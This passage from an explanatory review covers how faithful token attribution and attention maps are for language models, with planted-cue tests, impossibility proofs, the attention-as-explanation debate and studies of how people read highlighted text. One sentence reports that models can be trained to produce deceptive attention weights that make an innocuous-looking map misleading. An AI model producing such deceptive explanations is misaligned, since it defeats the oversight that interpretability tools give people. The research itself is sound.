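When an image contained the tag, maps of the spurious models generally highlighted it, but so did maps of normal models that didn't use the tag. The table shows how similar the maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical.

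| Method | Hand X-rays: model uses the tag | Hand X-rays: model ignores the tag | Dogs: model uses the tag | Dogs: model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image. In the dog images, it highlights the tag about equally whether or not the model uses it, so the highlighting is almost worthless as evidence of use. A test run only on models that use the tag would have missed this, and the five steps for text have the same gap.

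An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of spurious and normal models on such images and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their results are hard to interpret. For hand X-rays, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, so the maps from those other methods did differ. However, the structural similarity index they used also gives low values to noisy maps, and an engineer with one model has no second map to compare.

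In their more direct experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who were not warned about possible cues gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made them more doubtful, but they did not reject the model. Even with a warning, the median with SmoothGrad did not fall below 3. It fell to 2 only when participants had the warning and used a method that measures the model's dependence on a concept the user names in advance.

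*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation and argues that some may detect unknown cues after all. Neither result transfers directly to language models, since Adebayo and colleagues tested only images. A planted word is easier to see than a blur in an image, but text has hidden cues too, such as sentence length or the overlap between two sentences. Bastings and colleagues left such cues out of their tests because they doubted that anyone could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

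### How much a planted cue can prove

Critics object that an invented token that determines the label is far simpler than the evidence in ordinary text, where many words each contribute a little. *AttributionLab* (2023), which builds fully synthetic tests, concedes that they "may appear primitive" but compares them to a controlled laboratory. If a method can't find the one word that decides the answer, there is little reason to trust it on evidence spread over a paragraph.

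This reply justifies rejecting a method that fails, but only for the kind of model and the settings tested. For example, gradient times input should not be used to look for such cues in BERT, but it found every single-token cue in the LSTM. Planting the cues may also cause some of the failures. A model learns an invented token's embedding only from the planted examples, so methods that multiply by the embedding may treat that token differently from an ordinary word.

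The reply gives even less support to a method that passes. Several good results did not hold when the cue was one token longer, and ordinary evidence differs from a single decisive token in more ways than length.

Recent tests use more natural text and newer models. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) plants actors' names as cues in film reviews, much like the "eastwood" question, and studies a large language model by intervening on its internal states. Early layers add information to the representation of the name. Later attention heads, the components that compute attention weights, then use the name and change the prediction. The researchers built a new attribution method from the heads that directly affect the prediction, and it separated planted names from other words better than existing methods did. Because they developed the method by studying these same cues, it still needs to be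 tested on other kinds.

Some tests with labelled words lack this kind of ground truth. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) introduces an attribution method for language models and evaluates it partly on questions in which GPT-4o and GPT-5-Thinking marked the important words, keeping only the words that both marked. Because these labels come from other models, agreement with them measures plausibility, as agreement with human highlights does.

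### When maps disagree

Most users have no planted cue to check against and instead compare several maps. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often encountered conflicting explanations. They cared less about the exact scores than about the top features, their order and the direction of their effect.

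The researchers based six measures on these concerns. Suppose one map of the hotel review ranks "dirty", "rude", "room" and "staff" in that order, and another ranks "rude", "dirty", "staff" and "room". Both count "dirty" and "rude" towards a negative label. The first four measures in the table use only the top three words of each map, and the last two use all four.

| Measure | What it reports | Value |
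|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top words that both maps have | 0.67 |
| Sign agreement | the same, if the direction also matches | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | the same, if the position also matches | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, if position and direction match | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of word pairs in the same order | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the two rankings | 0.60 |

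Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to an LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. Rank agreement, the share of words in the same position in both lists, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two random orderings of the same 11 words would average 1/11, or about 0.09. But moving the top word to the end of a list shifts all the others, which is enough to reduce rank agreement to zero. Rank correlation is less sensitive to such shifts, and it was still only 0.2 to 0.4 between SHAP and the other methods and 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the others.

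Two methods can measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong, as they do on a model that needs only one of two words. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, either. In the planted-cue test, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision for BERT in every case, but that precision was only 0.29 for a single token in short reviews.

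Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicted a criminal risk score. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition (its plausibility).

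Fourteen participants had encountered disagreement in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The 86% of responses that the paper describes as showing arbitrary rules or uncertainty therefore came from 12 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree about them. This changes the model and doesn't show which attribution map of an existing model was right. A model on which the methods agree might be easier to explain, perhaps because it behaves more like a linear one, but their agreement wouldn't prove that their maps are faithful.

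Maps from one method can also differ when someone retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across training runs, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If "dirty" and "rude" always occur together, the model may rely on "dirty" after one training run and on "rude" after another. A faithful ranking must put a different word first in each case, so it can be stable only if it leaves the two words unordered.

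### A proof that some scores can mislead

The most general negative result concerns methods that many people prefer for their mathematical guarantees. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how a model's output would change if one input moved slightly from its current value. Using only the importance scores, the user must choose between two possible behaviours, such as the output rising or staying the same.

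Their theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The input can vary within some range around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question.
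- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are.

Under these conditions, any rule for reading the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the same chance for the second. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives one half for both, which already reaches the limit, so the scores cannot guarantee better results than guessing.

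A model with one input shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the present input is 1, $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. Completeness then requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0) = 1$, whether the output rises, stays flat or falls as the input moves past 1. If $f(0)$ changes to 1 and the curve near 1 stays the same, the score becomes 0. Any score can therefore occur with any behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because a rich class of models includes some that depend on only one input.

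The proof covers continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. It does not cover simple deletion, because a token that is only present or absent has two values. But a position that could hold any word in the vocabulary has thousands of possible values, so a score relative to a blank can't guarantee anything about what happens when "rude" becomes "impolite". This does not contradict the LSTM results, in which integrated gradients found every planted token in some tests. Those tests measure whether a method finds the token that accounts for a large difference from the baseline, and they use particular trained models, not the worst possible one.

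A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tables of data and three collections of images, but no text. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but all the methods were close to chance on images.

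The theorem leaves several possibilities open. Most methods are right about linear models, and the plain gradient correctly describes sufficiently small changes. A user can also make the change in question and run the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the input, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random trials on one input, the chance of detecting it is at least

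$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and there are no false alarms. If the fraction is 0.1, 22 trials give a 90% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. Such trials can show that a model relies on a hospital tag, but only if someone has thought of testing the tag.

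## Whether attention weights show what matters

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it processes a text, so reading them doesn't require deleting words or computing gradients. They are shares that add up to 1, so they look like ready-made importance scores. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes the usual assumption that a high weight from one word to another means a real influence, and notes that many visual tools reinforce it.

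However, an attention weight belongs to a single step inside the network, and several calculations lie between that step and the output.

### From an attention weight to the output

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work side by side. A head turns the internal state at every position $j$ into a list of numbers called a value vector, $v_j$. It then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The layer's attention output for position $i$ is the sum over all $H$ heads:

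$$o_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\, v_j^{(h)}$$

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, calculate what share of this output each term supplies:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

Each share depends on the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and whether the value vector and output point the same way. The shares add up to 1, but a share is negative if its value vector points in the opposite direction to the output. This invented example has one head, and each value vector is a single number.

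| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight times value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.80 | −0.1 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| "dirty" | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| "room" | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| total | 1.00 | | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The start marker gets 80% of the attention and slightly reduces the output. An attention map would make it look like by far the most important token.

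Even a large contribution to $o_i$ may have little effect on the model's answer. The layer adds $o_i$ to the residual stream, a running total kept at each position (*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, 2026). If that total is already large, the addition may hardly change it. Each layer also has a part that transforms every position separately, without attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) cites earlier work that located GPT's factual associations mainly in this part.

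There are also many weights to choose from. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model, has 16 layers with 32 heads each, so it has 512 attention weights for every pair of positions. Averaging them treats every head as equally important.

The most serious problem is that a position stops representing only its own word as it takes in information from other words. A head in a later layer that puts a high weight on "room" may be passing on information from "dirty", but the map colours "room". The same problem may have affected the LSTM in the beer-review test.

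### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their weight on the first token or two of a text, whatever those tokens mean. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that the weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere. It can do so harmlessly if the chosen token has a value vector close to zero. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the triangle inequality:

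$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j \Bigr\rVert \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \lVert v_j \rVert$$

If 95% of the weight goes to a value vector of length zero and the other value vectors have a length of at most 1, the head's output has a length of at most 0.05. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, researchers have confirmed that sinks have small value vectors in several model families, including BERT and LLaMA.

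Attention sinks can badly distort averages. Dangal and Shakya measured how much attention LLaMA-3.2-1B gives to earlier tokens, averaged over all heads and layers. A token 95 positions back received 87% less attention than one 5 positions back. At 100 positions back, the average jumped to 3.7 times its level at 5 positions, because some of the tokens measured at that distance were at the start of the text. The researchers left that distance out of their analysis.

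Sinks do have some effect on the output, though. Cunningham and Cirone found that sinks' value vectors oppose those of other tokens and so cancel some of the small contributions that accumulate from weak attention. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) likewise describes a learned subtraction. A model may therefore depend on its sinks, as it does on start markers.

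*OScaR* (2026) lists newer designs that counteract sinks, for example by adding a gate to the attention output or changing the rule that makes the weights add up to 1. So two models that depend on the same words could have very different attention maps because of their designs.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known dispute about attention maps concerns older, simpler models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, networks that process a text in both directions and produce a state for each word. A single attention mechanism takes a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. They argued that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

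They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives averages for four kinds of text. The last column is for a simpler model that transforms each word separately, so its states contain no context.

| Texts | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and deletion | Simple model: attention and gradients |
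|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes present | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that tau may be lower because unimportant words are ranked in arbitrary order. But this should lower the agreement between gradients and deletion just as much, and that agreement was generally much higher. The results for the simple model suggest that the low tau for attention is largely due to the mixing of context.

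The second test kept the states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Another set of weights highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. It was often possible to find almost entirely different weights that moved a prediction by no more than 0.01. Notes on patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them are decisive.

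A short calculation shows how this can happen. If the network has spread the evidence so evenly that every position has the same state $h$, then

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h = h$$

for any weights that add up to 1. The prediction then doesn't depend on the attention weights at all, although it may depend heavily on the word "waste".

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the weights rank the importance of the states that enter the attention layer, rather than that of the original words. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and recalculated the prediction. In models that weight whole sentences, erasing the highest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, erasing the highest weight changed the predicted class and erasing the random one did not. In 84% to 90%,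 neither erasure changed it.

They then erased weights one after another until the predicted class changed. Erasing them in order of gradient often took fewer erasures than erasing them in order of size. In every model that mixed context into its states, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. In models without that mixing, the size order did about as well as the gradient order or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results for the simple model.

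Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence of weak correlation but disputed the argument based on alternative weights. They objected that a trained part of the model computes the weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen numbers separately for each text and inserted them, though no trained model was known to produce them. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

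They first checked whether the models needed attention by giving every position the same weight. On news topics, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If equal weights work as well as learned ones, shuffled weights should too, so they dropped the news datasets. They also retrained models with different random starting weights. For notes without diabetes, this alone changed the attention weights considerably, so the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found there are less striking.

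Next, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. Their training objective was to minimise

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the new model's predictions and the original's, the second rewards a difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. On film reviews, the predictions differed by an average of only 0.014, while the attention weights differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. So trained models can also make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention weights, though the weights here were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace constructed.

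Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the weights to guide a simple network that processes each word without its context. The scores are F1 again.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
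| imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

They conclude that ordinary attention weights contain meaningful information about words, which the imitating models' weights mostly lack. But like ROAR, this test shows which words are useful for the task, not which ones the original model used. The imitating models' weights may also correctly show which positions those models use. The state at "was" in such a model can include information from "waste", but the simple network receives only "was".

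Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that an explanation need not be unique, since either of two words may be enough for a prediction, but that doesn't make an attention map faithful. Someone who sees "waste" highlighted will expect the prediction to depend on that word's weight, and Jain and Wallace showed that it may not. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say the results should give pause to researchers who want one faithful interpretation from attention. Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that people can also train models to produce deceptive attention weights, so an innocuous-looking map may be misleading.

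### Attention in current language models

Bastings and Filippova note that the dispute mostly involved classifiers with a single attention mechanism. The numerical results therefore don't apply to transformers, but the likely reason attention weights can mislead still does, because every transformer layer after the first works on states that already contain information from other words.

Cunningham and Cirone compared raw attention with their contribution weights in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the highest-scoring value vectors in each layer to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text, then did the same with the lowest-scoring ones. Raw attention was the worst guide to these effects. Multiplying it by the length of the value vector helped, and also accounting for direction gave the best results. They excluded sinks from the test; including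 them would have disadvantaged raw attention further. The test favours scores based on value vectors because it removes those vectors. It also measures the effects of positions inside the network, so even a good contribution weight may not describe the word printed at that position.

Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights in four small language models. They increased the weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a constant before the model scaled the weights to sum to 1. The largest constant increased attention to these tokens by 16% to 24% but did not improve predictions overall. In a separate experiment, inserting commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions. They conclude that such tokens matter because of what their internal states contain, not how much attention they receive. The evidence that the amount of attention doesn't matter is weak. In OPT-1.3B,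 for example, the average weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and they checked the increase only for tokens five positions back.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model broke the instruction and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These averages couldn't show whether the instruction had worked, but an average over all heads can hide a difference in the few that matter.

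### Learning which heads predict the effect of deletion

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head its own coefficient instead of averaging. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text $s_i$, such as a token or a sentence, as

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to that piece, averaged over the tokens of the answer being explained. If all the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are equal, the score is average attention.

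Suppose one head gives "dirty" a weight of 0.6 and "room" 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The plain average ranks "room" first, by 0.45 to 0.35. If deleting words shows that the first head better indicates which words matter, the coefficients for the two heads might become 0.9 and 0.1. "Dirty" then scores 0.55 and "room" 0.17.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues proceed in four steps:

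1. Take 2,000 prompts and let the model answer them.
2. For each prompt, make 32 random deletions that remove each token with a probability of one half, by blocking attention to it in every layer and head.
3. Measure how probable a sentence of the original answer is after each deletion.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of that sentence.

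The coefficients then stay fixed, so explaining a new answer takes no further deletions.

AT2 was tested on two models that answered from supplied documents, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on a reasoning model whose answers were traced to the text it had generated beforehand. One measure was how much an answer's probability fell after the five highest-scoring pieces of text were deleted, and the other was the linear datamodeling score. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as ContextCite, which fits scores to new deletions for every answer. Average attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, although AT2 used the same attention weights. Coefficients learned from a general set of prompts worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

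AT2's initial training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one run, even if the software has to recompute attention weights it didn't store. Fitting scores to each answer separately takes at least 32 runs for similar quality, so AT2 begins to save computation after roughly 2,000 answers. Both the training and the tests use deletions, so the usual doubts about unfamiliar inputs still apply.

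Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. On questions that required facts from two of several passages, keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the answers more than selecting passages by average attention or by 32 deletions per question.

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, avoid training by using a fixed rule based on how consistently a token receives the highest attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to more complex methods. But because the rule has no coefficients fitted to deletions, a user has less reason to expect it to work on an untested model.

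Like any map with one score per word, AT2 leaves out interactions between words. Attention also affects the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one that appears. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its attention heads may put weight on evidence for both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention is then an imperfect guide to why "cat" appeared.

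## What people conclude from highlighted text

A token map can fail in three ways. Its scores may not reflect what the model depends on, readers may misjudge the scores from the colours, or readers may understand the map correctly and still make no better decisions. Deletion tests and planted cues check only the scores, so researchers need experiments with readers to detect the other two failures.

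### How readers judge the colours

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 150 short sentences from English reviews to 50 people on a crowdsourcing site. Each word had a red background, and a stronger red meant the word was more important to a model that judged whether the review was positive or negative. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

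The scores were actually random numbers, drawn afresh for each participant. Someone who read the map as intended would therefore rate a word by its colour alone. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings to estimate the effect of each property of a word while holding the others constant. Colour had by far the largest effect, but several other things mattered too:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that they rose because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
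- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Clearly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour.
- A word got a lower rating if more of the other words in its sentence were darker.
- Ratings drifted upwards over the course of the experiment.

The test statistic for colour was 729, and none of these other effects exceeded 4.4. Readers were plainly responding to the colours, although the statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise, not how far it shifts the ratings.

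The effect of positive and negative words suggests that people judge a word's importance partly by the map and partly by their own opinion of what should matter. One participant rated the importance of a full stop highlighted in red as only 3, unsure why a full stop would be important. Someone who reads maps this way would also discount a correct map of a model that relies on a shortcut.

Of these distortions, only word length appeared in all three studies. The second study had 25 German speakers and used a fact-checking task. The third had 60 participants and used integrated gradients instead of random scores.

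The third study also tested two corrections. One replaced the colours with bars of equal width, one for each word. The effect of word length disappeared, but readers still judged words relative to their neighbours. The other used the earlier ratings to lighten words that people tended to overrate and darken those they underrated. This removed the upward drift, but word length then distorted the ratings in a different way.

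Adjacent words can also affect a word's rating. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the experiment with sentences from Wikipedia, using random scores for 64 participants and SHAP scores for another 36. With random scores, a dark "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A dark neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left, which would make a general correction hard to design. These effects were again much weaker than the effect of colour. Jacovi and colleagues question whether maps should keep scoring single words, but they did not test a map that scores phrases.

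### What the display can hide

Highlighting software may convert scores into shades by dividing each score by the largest one in the same text. Every text then has a word in the darkest shade, even if that word matters little.

Suppose a model gives two hotel reviews a probability of 0.95 of being negative. The table gives leave-one-out scores for two words from each.

| Review | Word | Probability without it | Score | Shade, scaled within the review | Shade, same scale for both |
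|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "dirty" | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | "rude" | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | "lift" | 0.93 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.025 |
| B | "lobby" | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0125 |

When each map has its own scale, "lift" is as dark as "dirty", although deleting "lift" hardly affects the model. The map of review B correctly shows that "lift" matters twice as much as "lobby", but it doesn't show that both matter little.

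Using one scale for all the texts solves this. Jacovi and colleagues divided all their SHAP scores by 0.405, the largest in their data. But each chart of their results has its own colour scale. One chart seems to show an effect of neighbouring words, but they warn in a footnote that the colours exaggerate minimal differences and that the effect was not statistically significant.

When texts share one colour scale, a single extreme score can make every other text look pale. Some participants in Schuff and colleagues' study treated very light colours as no colour. Printing the largest score beside each map would at least let a careful reader tell the two reviews apart.

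Many maps also don't show the direction of an effect. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores each token by the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under two updated versions of a model, so the highlighting doesn't show which version made the token more likely.

Readers expect whole words, so software often has to merge the scores of word pieces. Suppose a model splits "unhelpful" into "un", with a score of 0.6, and "helpful", with −0.5. The software could use their sum (0.1), their average (0.05), or the score furthest from zero (0.6). If "staff" has a score of 0.2, it looks more important than "unhelpful" when the software uses the sum or average, but less important when it uses the score furthest from zero. For methods such as integrated gradients, only the sum preserves the total of all the scores, but it hides how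 strongly the model responds to each piece.

Some important tokens have no visible text to colour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that large scores were concentrated on whitespace, delimiters and the question. The indent token scored in the top 5% in 29.5% of its occurrences. A reader can easily overlook a coloured indent, and software that colours only letters would not show it at all.

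Finally, published maps can mislead because someone chose them. If only 5% of a method's maps look sensible, 200 texts will still yield about ten that do. A random sample would give a fairer impression, as long as the developer also reports how it was drawn. Selection also matters when people explain a model's answer by showing influential training documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a measure of how useful a set of such documents is, and find that common ways of choosing them often score worse than random choice.

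### Predicting what a model will do

If highlighting helps someone understand a model, it should help them predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) with 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. In one task, the students studied examples, then predicted the model's output for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted its output for an edited version of that input.

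Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation on film reviews and on a table of personal data used to predict income. Students predicted each of the model's outputs twice, first without explanations and then with them. Half of the model's original outputs were wrong, so students could not succeed just by giving the right answer.

None of the five explanation methods clearly helped with film reviews. Students were right 62.7% of the time without explanations, and LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of error of 9.6. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points from 70.7%, with a margin of 8.8. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit for text. A difference between the two kinds of data is still plausible, because the same few columns describe every person in a table, while a word highlighted in one review may not appear in the next.

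One of the failures came from the scores rather than from how readers interpreted them. The model had classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, which suggested that changing them would have little effect on the model's answer. The edited version replaced three of those words, and the answer changed to negative. After seeing explanations from the various methods, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

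The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so there was no evidence that higher-rated explanations helped the students more. Replacing the students with a language model might make such tests cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a model can bypass the explanations.

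Professionals can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts income and a tool that plots the influence of each column, either SHAP or one for a simpler type of model. The researchers had planted problems in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants found this problem, three noticed that two columns contained the same information, and only one noticed that a column used several names for the same employer. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but that is clear without a plot. All 11 had one of the tools, so these numbers don't show how many would have found the problems without it.

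In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues found that few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious, and even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. More experienced participants did this less. The study used plots of tabular data rather than highlighted text, but it shows that people familiar with models can still trust a meaningless explanation.

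People's sense of what matters in a text is also a poor guide to what a language model uses. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people the step-by-step reasoning that two models wrote for simple maths problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

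The test is harder than it sounds. In one example, the marked sentence gives the length of a sprint as 60 metres. An earlier sentence also gives the length, but deleting it changes nothing, presumably because the number is still in the original problem. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model began by working out something else. Participants may have understood where the number came from and still answered incorrectly. But they would make the same mistake if they judged a map based on single deletions by what seemed sensible.

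### Checking a chatbot's answers

Many people care more about whether a chatbot's answer is right than about understanding the chatbot. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to mark key facts in a question and the places in the answer that use them. The software then showed matching facts in the same colour. The models wrote these marks themselves, so the marks are not importance scores.

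Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, spending at most two minutes on each answer. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same kind of answers with the highlights removed.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

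The highlights saved time but made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. The students varied a lot, so the 5.7-point gain on right answers could be due to chance, but the 17.4-point loss on wrong answers is less likely to be.

If a share $q$ of a chatbot's answers is right, these figures imply that highlights change the user's overall accuracy by

$$5.7\,q - 17.4\,(1-q)$$

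percentage points, which is positive when $q$ is above about 0.75. Suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. With highlights, users would wrongly reject about 140 of the right answers instead of 191, but they would accept 45 of the 100 wrong ones instead of 28. That may be a good trade for homework and a bad one for medical advice.

Nguyen and colleagues also cite research from before chatbots in which good highlights helped people classify texts faster and more easily, while poor ones made them less accurate. The benefit of highlights therefore depends partly on whether they mark the evidence the reader needs.

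People seem to judge an answer better when given something to check it against than when given reasons to believe it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers by less, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of checking answers that an AI system had drawn from a document. People who received a few relevant passages worked faster than those who had only the full document, and did about equally well. Explanations from a language model also sped people up, but led them to trust wrong answers, especially long ones. The passages came from a keyword search that did not examine how the AI system had produced its answer, so they helped people check the answer but did not show what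 the system had used.

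## Scoring the words in training data

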